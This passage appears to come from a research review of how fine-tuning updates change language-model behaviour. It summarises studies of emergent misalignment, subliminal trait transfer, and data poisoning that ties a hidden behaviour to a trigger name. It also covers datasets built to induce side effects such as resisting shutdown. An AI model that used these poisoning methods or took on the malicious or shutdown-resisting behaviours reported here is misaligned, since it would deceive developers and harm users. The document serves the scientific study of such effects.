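One objection is that these are deliberate edits, and there is good evidence that training would rarely make them. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on six languages and then disturbed the 1% of weights that had changed least in percentage terms. Perplexity on Chinese text rose above 71,000, compared with 6.8 when they disturbed the 1% that had changed most. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore barely changed the most sensitive weights. Step size also limits the change. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.000001, even 3,000 steps in one direction would change a weight of 0.83 by less than 0.4%. Adapters attached only to the attention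 layers can't change super weights at all, because those are in the MLP layers.

Training can still do this kind of damage if it concentrates on the wrong weights. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 of the highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, and accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7% to 25.3%. Training 4,096 of them did no better, while training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%. Training is not usually restricted this way, and the random comparison used only one run, but the result shows that gradient descent doesn't necessarily avoid damaging changes.

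So the objection is right about how often ordinary training would cause such a collapse, but that doesn't make distance a sound basis for prediction. A guarantee that covers every update of a given length has to allow for the worst one, which is disastrous because of super weights. A more useful guarantee would also have to restrict the update's direction. Less dramatic mismatches between distance and forgetting also occur in normal training. Shenfeld and colleagues saw large weight changes without forgetting and forgetting after small ones.

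### Outputs or weights as a basis for theory

Output change has a basic advantage over weight change, because different weights can compute the same function. Zhu and colleagues rotated a model's attention matrices, which changed the weights but not the outputs, so the KL was zero. A theory of behavior should treat the original and rotated models as the same at that point, although they may respond differently to further training.

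The drawback of KL is that it can be measured only once a model exists. Developers can track it during a run and stop at a chosen limit, but they can't use it to forecast from the training data. The minimum of −ln p is a partial exception, since they can estimate p by sampling from the base model. Comparing this minimum with the reverse KL of finished runs would show how much of the output change the task requires.

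Like a generalization bound, KL on the new task can miss spillover. Measuring KL on old prompts avoids this problem for the prompts that developers think to include. If they have the correct answers to those prompts, they can measure forgetting directly, but KL doesn't require those answers and may reveal a change before accuracy falls.

Closeness in outputs is therefore a better measure of what training has done than closeness in weights, which is a poor substitute. But a forecast still has to account for the weights, because training acts on them. It needs to predict the direction of the update and how sensitive the outputs are to it, on both old and new inputs. The Fisher matrix gives that sensitivity in principle, but in a three-layer network the Fisher-weighted measure explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting, even though the update was already known.

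## Broad side effects of small and narrow updates

Fine-tuning can make a model forget, but it can also add behavior that nobody trained for, on inputs that have little to do with the training data. Some of the best-known cases involve a rank-1 update or a training set of a few hundred short answers. These cases are a hard test for the idea that small changes are easy to theorize.

### Emergent misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

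Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts that Betley had fine-tuned a model on insecure code for a different project and asked it about its own alignment. Betley's coauthor Owain Evans told Qureshi (2026) that such models can become deceptive, give malicious advice and praise the Nazis, although the fine-tuning data contain only code with security flaws.

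Later that year, Turner and colleagues looked for a minimal version of the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe and repeat the setup. The training data include bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. The only trainable part is a single rank-1 adapter. To measure misalignment, researchers ask the trained model eight harmless questions many times, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

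Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 6,000 financial questions with risky answers, and the share of misaligned answers jumped soon after training began. A rank-1 update was enough to cause this misalignment, but the update was not necessarily small in magnitude, because the software multiplied the product of the adapter's two matrices by 256. The multiplier was 2 in a second set of runs, which used rank-32 adapters throughout the network.

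Turner and colleagues also reported that the adapter's direction turned suddenly during training as the model became misaligned. This would be useful to a theory, because it would make the onset of misalignment visible in the weights. To look for such turns, Rao and colleagues compared the adapter at each step with the adapter five steps earlier and five steps later. They found one sudden turn, near step 200, but it didn't coincide with a change in misalignment. In later phases of training, the adapter turned repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse. The scoring rule can also make a gradual change look abrupt, since an answer whose alignment score drops from 31 to 29 goes from acceptable to misaligned.

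Their other main finding is that the model's recovery can be reversed. At first, about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to cure the model, and further training on risky advice didn't bring the misalignment back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could make the cured model misaligned again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. They did reproduce the basic effect, though in only one model and mostly with one kind of data, so their results count mainly against the sudden transition and the quick cure.

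Surface features of the data also matter in larger models. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training sets but kept their content, for instance by turning medical advice into Python functions. This lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. They also tested whether different datasets push a model in the same "misalignment direction", which would make the effect easy to describe. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

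### Old bird names and a 19th-century persona

Training on harmless data can also change a model's behavior well beyond the trained task, which Betley and colleagues call weird generalization. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the training set behind the bird-name result. Each prompt asks for a species of bird, and each answer is one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. After this training, GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona. The effect was much weaker in models with downloadable weights. The full list of names would fit in a few kilobytes, so training data with a short description can still have wide effects.

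Evans described to Qureshi a related experiment in which researchers trained a model on 90 innocent personal facts, such as a favorite composer. Each fact fits many people, but together they fit only Adolf Hitler. The trained model gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data.

Evans's leading explanation, like that of Marks and colleagues, is that training changes the character the model plays. Given what the model learned in pretraining, a generally malicious assistant is more probable than one that is ethical about everything except Python. This helps explain why the behavior spreads in a recognizable direction, but Evans says a full explanation is still missing.

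### The spillover theorem

Awasthi and colleagues explain spillover with gradients instead of characters. A linear model with two weights and the output θ1x1 + θ2x2 shows the main idea. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights is the input itself. To raise the output by 1 on the input (10, 0), gradient descent therefore raises θ1 by only 0.1 and leaves θ2 unchanged. This small update also raises the output on the input (9, 4) by 0.9.

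We can learn little from how far the weights move, because that distance depends on the scale of the inputs. If we write the same two inputs in units ten times as large, they become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.4). The weights then have to move by 1 instead of 0.1, but the outputs still change by 1 and 0.9.

The theorem extends this to non-linear models and to several training examples. It uses three quantities.

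- The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all weight changes that combine the base model's gradients on the training examples. Here it is the line along θ1.
- The tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how much these weight changes affect other inputs. It is the smallest typical (root-mean-square) change in output on the evaluation inputs that a move of length 1 within the tangent space can cause. If (9, 4) is the only evaluation input, γ is 9.
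- σ is the largest change in the training outputs that a move of length 1 can cause, which is 10 here.

If R is the total size of the edits to the training outputs, then

spillover ≥ c(γR/σ)²,

where spillover is half the average squared change in output on the evaluation inputs and c is a constant. In the example, γR/σ is 9 × 1/10 = 0.9, which is exactly the change on (9, 4). With the smaller inputs it is 0.9 × 1/1, which is the same.

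The proof first bounds how far the parameters must move. If a move of length 1 changes the training outputs by at most σ, then edits of size R require a move of at least about R/σ. In the lazy regime, the update is close to a combination of the base model's gradients on the training examples, so almost all of the movement stays inside the tangent space. By the definition of γ, a move of length R/σ in that space changes the evaluation outputs by at least γR/σ. The last step is to show that curvature can't cancel this change if the edits are small enough.

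Penalizing distance doesn't solve the problem. In the linear example, halving the update halves the side effect to 0.45 but also halves the intended edit to 0.5. We could instead add (9, 4) to the training set and require its output to stay the same. The weights then change by 0.1 and −0.225, which makes the update about two and a half times as long as the original. The side effect on (9, 4) disappears, but the output on (0, 4), which the original update didn't change, falls by 0.9.

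Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data from two populations. They changed the targets for 32 examples from one population and measured the spillover, or how much the outputs changed on the other. In a small network with one attention layer, the average squared change rose from 0.006 when the populations shared no directions to 0.149 when they shared all of them. Penalizing the length of the updates made them much shorter, but spillover stayed large where the overlap was high. Moving the second population further away often increased the spillover, as in the linear example, where the output on (90, 40) rises by 9.

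The experiments cover only simple models, and the theorem assumes a squared-error loss and few training examples, conditions that most post-training doesn't meet. Training sets for emergent misalignment, for instance, often contain thousands of examples. The number of examples matters because γ reflects the least harmful direction in the tangent space, and each new example can add a less harmful one. Suppose we add a second training example, (0, 10), and require that its output not change. The update is the same as before, and the output on (9, 4) still rises by 0.9. But the tangent space now includes the direction (4, −9), which doesn't affect the output on (9, 4), so γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

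The theorem also counts every change in output equally. It can show that training on insecure code must alter a model's answers to other questions, but not that the new answers will be malicious.

### Wide effects can still be computable

The theorem seriously undermines the expectation that small updates have narrow effects. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that their effects are predictable, because it is a result about the lazy regime, where the neural tangent kernel makes even broad side effects computable. For example, we could have calculated the rise of 0.9 on (9, 4) before training, from the two inputs and the size of the edit.

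This can help with language models only if the calculation works for real side effects and someone chooses the right inputs to check. Evans gave Qureshi an example of how hard that choice can be. Researchers trained a model on a mix of ordinary recipes and seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave reasonable advice such as freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

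### Subliminal learning

The best case for the calculation is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers associated with owls. The effect was strongest when teacher and student came from the same base model.

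Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for this when both models start from the same weights and each takes a single small step. Suppose the teacher's training moves its weights by Δ. To first order, its output on any input x changes by ⟨∇f(x; θ0), Δ⟩. If the student takes one gradient step to match that output, with a squared-error loss and learning rate η, its weights move by

η⟨∇f(x; θ0), Δ⟩∇f(x; θ0).

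The inner product of this move with Δ is η⟨∇f(x; θ0), Δ⟩², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the teacher took its step to reduce some loss, then to first order the student's step can't increase that loss.

In the linear example, let the teacher be the model that learned to give a higher output on (10, 0). The student never sees that input and learns only to match the teacher on (9, 4), where the teacher's output is 0.9 higher than the student's. The shortest update that does this is about (0.084, 0.037), and it also raises the student's output on (10, 0) by 0.84. The student has learned most of what the teacher learned from an input that seems unrelated.

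Real training takes many steps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two gradients stay aligned. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked this with small networks that classify handwritten digits and have three extra outputs that stand for no digit. The student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. The gradient for copying the teacher and the gradient for recognizing digits were aligned on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak first-order effect can thus build up over a run. A temporary KL penalty that kept the student's extra outputs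 near their original values lowered accuracy only to 49%.

The theorem doesn't cover every case of subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences can also pass between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures, though these effects were usually small. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and data order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase among them of 0.8 points. Even between identical models, part of the effect came from how often the teacher produced each number. In the Pythia models tested, training students on numbers drawn at random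 with the teacher's frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the same-model effect.

Researchers disagree about the role of the training algorithm. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student mainly learns a steering vector (a fixed addition to its internal activations) and fails to learn it with plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent, but only at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. A kernel derived for plain gradient descent may therefore describe the effect but not the training runs in which people usually see it.

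### Forecasts before training

To make a practical forecast, researchers need to use a dataset and a base model to predict behavior that isn't in the data. One approach uses persona vectors, which *Where is the Mind?* describes as the difference between a model's activations when it is prompted to show a trait and when it is prompted to suppress it. These vectors can predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, but researchers have to name the trait first.

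Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate the effects of training without training the model. They ran the base model on a training set, averaged its activations, and added a multiple of that average to its activations while it answered test questions. This took about 20% as much computing time as fine-tuning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favorite. The training sets came from biased sources, but the researchers had filtered out anything that seemed related to the item.

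| Favorite | Base model | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts are good for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the preference for New York, so that change probably came from fine-tuning in general. The researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the outcome, developers couldn't choose that multiple before training.

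Li and colleagues predicted which prompts would bring out emergent misalignment. For each of 822 prompts, they measured the angle between the base model's activations and their average on the training data. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts with smaller angles, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Under the kernel view, we would expect something like this, because inputs with similar activations tend to have similar gradients. This result doesn't conflict with Awasthi and colleagues' finding about distance, since the angle ignores scale. For example, (9, 4) and (90, 40) are at the same angle to (10, 0).

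The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the network layer that gave the best result, though many other layers also worked. The method was much worse at distinguishing between similar prompts. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change its average harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance barely predicted these changes. A direction fitted to the trained model's scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but it can only be found after training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards, but its predictor also had to be fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts.

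*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) made a much larger test possible by releasing 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. The datasets look like ordinary post-training data but each cause at least one of eight unexpected behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving. In a study of 64 of the datasets, 63% of machine learning researchers' guesses named a behavior that the dataset causes, compared with 50% of random guesses and 86% of guesses by a GPT-5.6 model. However, many of the datasets cause several behaviors, and the model was often right because it answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets cause. When only the intended behavior counted, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guesses.

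The side effects of these datasets are unusually hard to predict, because much of the search favored effects that other models failed to predict. Some are also modest, or disappear when the training is repeated. Even so, 72% of the datasets caused their side effects in all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried, so predicting these effects may not require the exact weights of the base model.

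One of their search methods provides direct evidence for the first-order approach. They wrote answers that show a behavior and neutral answers to the same prompts, then trained a generator to produce examples whose gradients would favor the first kind of answer over the second in a single fine-tuning step. Full fine-tuning on datasets of these examples often caused the behavior, so researchers can use the one-step effect to find side effects deliberately. It is harder to use for an unknown dataset because researchers must specify the behavior before they can calculate the effect.

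### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

A one-step calculation adds up the separate effects of the training examples. Clarke and colleagues show that this can fail badly. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A student trained on the combined set answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and none of the others.

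Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave no German answers, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists gave at most 4%. The effect also appeared in settings that don't depend on subliminal learning:

- With 600 archaic bird names given to Michael, Qwen3-8B showed a 19th-century persona in 8% of its answers to Michael. With 20,000 modern names given to other users as well, it did so in 72%.
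- Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, under a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. When four fifths of the examples were instead honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%.
- A small image classifier learned to label digits with a white patch as 7. Adding unpatched digits with correct labels raised the share of errors on patched digits of other kinds from 10% to 61%.

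Harmless examples can also turn a harmless dataset into a harmful one when the model is linear in its weights, so this result doesn't rule out a linear theory. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, one that equals 10 when the task is present and one that equals 1 when the name Michael is present. A poisoned example has both, so its input is (10, 1), and its target change is 1. Training on it alone gives the update (0.099, 0.0099), so nearly all of the change comes from the task weight. On a chat prompt that mentions Michael but doesn't involve the task, (0, 1), the output rises by only 0.01.

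If we add a clean example, (10, 0), with a target change of 0, the only update that fits both examples is (0, 1), which raises the output on the chat prompt by 1. This update is ten times as long as the previous one, even though the added example has a target change of 0. The kernel between the clean example and the chat prompt is zero, so training on the clean example alone would not affect that prompt. This rules out the task as an explanation for the rise. In kernel regression, the interaction between the two examples comes from K⁻¹, which adjusts each example's weight to account for all the others.

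Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a similar model. They use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and predict that the student will show a fraction

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

of the teacher's trait. Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and with q equal to 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 76%. This is close to the observed change from 0% to 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence. The formula also implies that unrelated clean data should not help. In the German experiment, replacing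 the clean lists with general instructions did reduce the effect to zero.

Forecasting methods that treat examples separately would miss this interaction. On the first training step, the clean example in the linear model has no effect, because the base model already gives the right output for it. It affects training only after the poisoned example has started to change that output. Averaging activations over the whole dataset, as Wang and colleagues did, would probably predict that clean data dilutes the effect of the poisoned data. They acknowledge that mixed datasets would be harder and leave them for later work. Kernel regression on the full dataset could capture the interaction, but nobody seems to have tried it on these examples.

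There are also signs that it would not be enough. Standard kernel regression describes training by plain gradient descent, yet students trained this way never answered Michael in German. In the bird-name experiment, plain gradient descent taught the persona but didn't tie it to the name. The regression model doesn't explain these differences, or why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Adapter size made less difference, since Gemma learned the behavior at every rank from 1 to 64.

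## Whether post-training is more predictable than pretraining

Even the failed forecasts of side effects relied on a working language model whose activations and gradients researchers can measure, and pretraining starts without one. But the average loss in pretraining falls very regularly as developers use more computing power, so which stage is more predictable depends on what one wants to predict.

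### Regular averages and particular answers

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as training grows. A common form is

L = E + A/Cᵃ,

where C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that would remain however large C became, and researchers fit the constants A and a to completed runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports runs with roughly 10²¹ to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Over this thousandfold range, the loss on unseen code fell from 0.246 to 0.194 bits per byte of text, and the loss on mathematical reasoning fell from 0.890 to 0.587. Magic fitted its curve to these same runs, so they don't test it as a forecast. Such a curve also holds for only one training recipe. Magic's recipe matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less computation.

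Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings varied, so small differences in score may not mean much.

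We can infer even less about particular behaviors from an average loss. In the perturbation experiment described earlier, two copies of a model had similar losses but gave different answers to 16% of benchmark questions.

Average post-training results also follow regular patterns, though over a much narrower range. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint scaling law to pretraining and reinforcement learning in models that play chess. For a given amount of total computation, the law predicts the best reward a model can reach and how to divide the computation between the two stages. Its predictions closely followed the best measured runs, but the models had only 50 to 680 million parameters. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that lowering a coding model's pretraining loss improved its performance after reinforcement learning.

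The advantage of post-training is clearer when researchers want to predict particular answers. If the base model's features stay nearly fixed, researchers can use its gradients to calculate how training on one prompt will affect the model's answer to another. They can't do this for pretraining, which has to build the features. When Chizat and colleagues forced image networks to keep their random starting features, accuracy fell sharply.

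Whether features stay fixed during fine-tuning depends partly on the learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on assistant conversations. At equal training loss, runs with higher learning rates had rotated the main directions of the model's activations further from those of the base model and lost more accuracy on six general benchmarks. Early in training, a longer step changed the features roughly in proportion to its length but reduced the loss less than proportionally, so a high learning rate changes the features more for the same progress on the task.

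### The inherited kernel

The main objection to this comparison is that a theory that predicts fine-tuning from the kernel leaves out the hardest part, which is explaining what the model learns in pretraining. The kernel depends on the base model's gradients, which reflect everything the model learned in pretraining, and the theory takes those gradients as given.

The kernel formula can predict how fine-tuning will change a model, but it can't explain why pretraining gave the model the features that the prediction depends on. Suppose a model's score for a harmful answer is θ·h(x), where h(x) is a vector of two features that pretraining learned and fine-tuning doesn't change. In model A, insecure code has the features (1, 0) and an ordinary chat has (0, 1). In model B, the chat has the same features but the code has (1, 1), perhaps because pretraining associated insecure code with malice.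 Fine-tuning then raises the score on the code by 1. In model A, the smallest change to θ that does this is (1, 0), which doesn't affect the score on the chat. In model B it is (0.5, 0.5), which raises the score on the chat by 0.5. The formula predicts both results correctly from the features.

Some proofs avoid this difficulty by assuming a very limited kind of pretraining. The theorem by Malladi and colleagues requires the base model to be close to solving the new task already. Sun and Raskutti drop that condition in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (2026). They prove that the linearized model is accurate for a sufficiently wide transformer. They also prove that, if training stops at the right time, the average squared error is at most proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of fine-tuning examples.

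However, in their proof the pretrained weights stay very close to their random starting values, at a distance that shrinks as the network gets wider. The kernel is nearly constant in that region, so pretraining hardly changes it either. The theorem therefore describes a base model whose kernel comes almost entirely from the network's design, so it doesn't explain the useful kernels of real base models, which depend on features learned from text.

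A reasonable reply is that people can use a measured quantity without explaining it. An engineer can measure how far a weight stretches a spring and predict the effect of other light weights without knowing how the metal's atoms bond. Developers can likewise measure the kernel of the model they are about to fine-tune. This reply doesn't work as well for pretraining, because the kernel at random weights soon stops being relevant.

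But the measurement applies to only one base model, so developers can't use it to predict how a model they have yet to pretrain will respond to the same data. Experiments on existing models can provide some guidance, since most of the datasets that Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built to cause side effects in one model also did so in five others. The kernel formula doesn't explain this observed regularity.

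The alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws a more modest lesson from the neural tangent kernel. He advises researchers to at least check that their alignment methods work in the local linear regime, where in a sense everything is there at the start and training only changes the weights slightly. This check guards against relying on the intuition that training builds structure slowly. For example, a plan to catch a dangerous ability by watching its parts form one at a time would fail if the base model already had the parts and a small update only had to combine them.

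Christiano didn't claim that real training is linear, and noted that taking many gradient steps is valuable in practice. Christiano also didn't see a way to make more progress on alignment in the linear case than in the general one. This seriously challenges the argument from small changes, because a model's response to training could be easy to calculate while choosing safe training remained just as hard.

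### The cost of measuring it

*Helpful or Harmful Data* (2024) uses a measured kernel to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's prediction. It measures contribution with the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding an example to every possible subset of the others. Even 20 examples have about a million subsets, so fine-tuning a model on each would be impractical. Kernel regression replaces those runs with calculations on gradients that researchers compute only once.

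For a model with 7 billion weights, the gradient of a single output takes up 14 GB in bf16, so 10,000 gradients would take up 140 TB. Researchers can compress each gradient with a random projection, which approximately preserves the inner products that the kernel needs. The computing time is harder to avoid. Calculating the gradient on an example takes about as long as training on it once, so measuring a whole dataset takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning. For one short run, developers might as well train the model and test it. A forecast saves computation mainly when they want to compare many possible datasets, or when training would repeat the same examples many times.

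The kernel predicts how a chosen output changes on a chosen prompt, so it can miss behavior that nobody thought to test. Developers could feasibly check a million prompts, sort them by the size of the predicted change, and read the answers to the most affected. But if a behavior appears on only one prompt in 10 million, there is a 90% chance that none of the million prompts would bring it out, and testing the finished model on the same prompts would then miss it too. Developers could also use gradients to search for prompts with unusually large predicted changes, but they would still have to decide which outputs matter.

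### Longer pretraining and more fragile models

The spring comparison also depends on knowing which weights count as light. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that this can change during pretraining. They took copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same data, using the learning rate that worked best for that copy.

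More pretraining kept improving the base model but eventually made it worse after fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on Anthropic's conversation data, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It was also about 2% worse on standard benchmarks, about level with a version pretrained on half as many tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

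They then trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. To test sensitivity without fine-tuning, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had seen, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. After enough pretraining, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of training on more tokens. Lowering the learning rate reduced the damage but sometimes made the model worse at the new task.

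Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But if random noise with variance γ² later disturbs every weight in a network of width d, having learned that feature raises the expected loss by 2dγ²σ. The net change is

σ(2dγ² − σ),

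so learning the feature does more harm than good if σ is less than 2dγ². With a width of 100 and a γ of 0.05, this threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 in noise damage. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers it by only 0.09 and adds 0.15.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Suppose pretraining requires a feature to have strength 1 and the new task requires strength 3. If the network never learned the feature, fine-tuning leaves it at 0, and its contribution to the pretraining loss is (0 − 1)² = 1. If the network did learn it, fine-tuning moves it to 3, and the contribution becomes (3 − 1)² = 4. Springer and colleagues prove that in this setting, without a penalty on moving away from the base model, longer pretraining must eventually increase the pretraining loss after fine-tuning if the two tasks differ enough. A penalty delays this but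 makes the network worse at the new task.

The size of an update therefore means little without a measure of the base model's sensitivity. The same random noise can have a minor effect on a model early in pretraining but damage a later version with the same architecture. For this reason, better base models may not be easier to analyze. They may start closer to their targets and so need a smaller update, but smaller changes may also be enough to damage them.

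It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models. Springer and colleagues didn't see catastrophic overtraining in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter and the 7-billion-parameter models only about 430, so the larger models may not have trained long enough to show the effect. If this ratio determines when the effect appears, a trillion-parameter model would need an implausible amount of text to show it.

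Rofin and colleagues suggest a different cause. They argue that lowering the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, as developers usually do, moves the model into a sharper region, where the loss curves more steeply. For a loss shaped like a parabola with curvature s, a gradient step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs. If s exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. That limit is 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 20,000 at 0.0001, so a lower rate lets the model stay in sharp regions that a higher rate would push it out of.

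They tested this on saved copies of five language models. Computing the sharpness of a large model is infeasible, so they added random noise to the weights and measured how sensitive the outputs were to it. In the two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, sensitivity stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in pretraining. The number of tokens alone doesn't easily explain this timing, although Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the learning rate is the cause. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate always fell to zero, yet sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so those experiments don't separate the two explanations.

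Neither study tested reinforcement learning, which may be less affected. Zhu and colleagues argue that it moves the weights mostly in directions of low curvature. When they restricted it to the principal weights, which supervised fine-tuning tends to target, training went worse than with any other subset they tried. Training only small, non-principal weights followed nearly the same course as training all the weights. If they are right, tests that use random noise may overstate how fragile a base model is under reinforcement learning.

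### Reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining

Post-training may not stay small. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated in 2025 that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% as much computation as pretraining its base model. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much training computation as o1, released four months earlier, and that figure almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning. *How well does RL scale* finds that GPT-5's results are consistent with a further tenfold increase. Epoch AI calculated that, at this pace, reinforcement learning could match the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to the overall rate for training computation, about fourfold a year.

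xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) soon described a reinforcement learning run "at pretraining scale", though without giving a figure. In 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning took 1.4 million GPU hours in one full training pipeline, or 17% of the total. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor puts 85% of the model's computation into its own additional training, including reinforcement learning. The table compares the reported shares, which don't all use the same denominator.

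| Model or pipeline | Training counted | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Under 0.01% of pretraining |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning | Under 1% of pretraining |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | About 20% of pretraining |
| Pipeline in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* | Reinforcement learning | 17% of total |
| Composer 2.5 | All training after Kimi K2.5 | 85% of total |

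Reinforcement learning's share may keep growing. In the chess experiments, the best share rose from about 20% in the smallest models to 28% in the largest. Policy could also increase it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies slow their progress by agreeing on limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that limiting only this loss could encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning.

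However, using more computation doesn't necessarily change the parameters more. In the pipeline that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* describes, most of the GPU time for reinforcement learning went into generating answers. Developers can use ten times as much computation by making the answers longer or by scoring more of them before each training step. Neither makes the steps larger or more numerous, and averaging over more answers makes each step less noisy. A theory that assumes small parameter changes could still apply when computation grows in this way.

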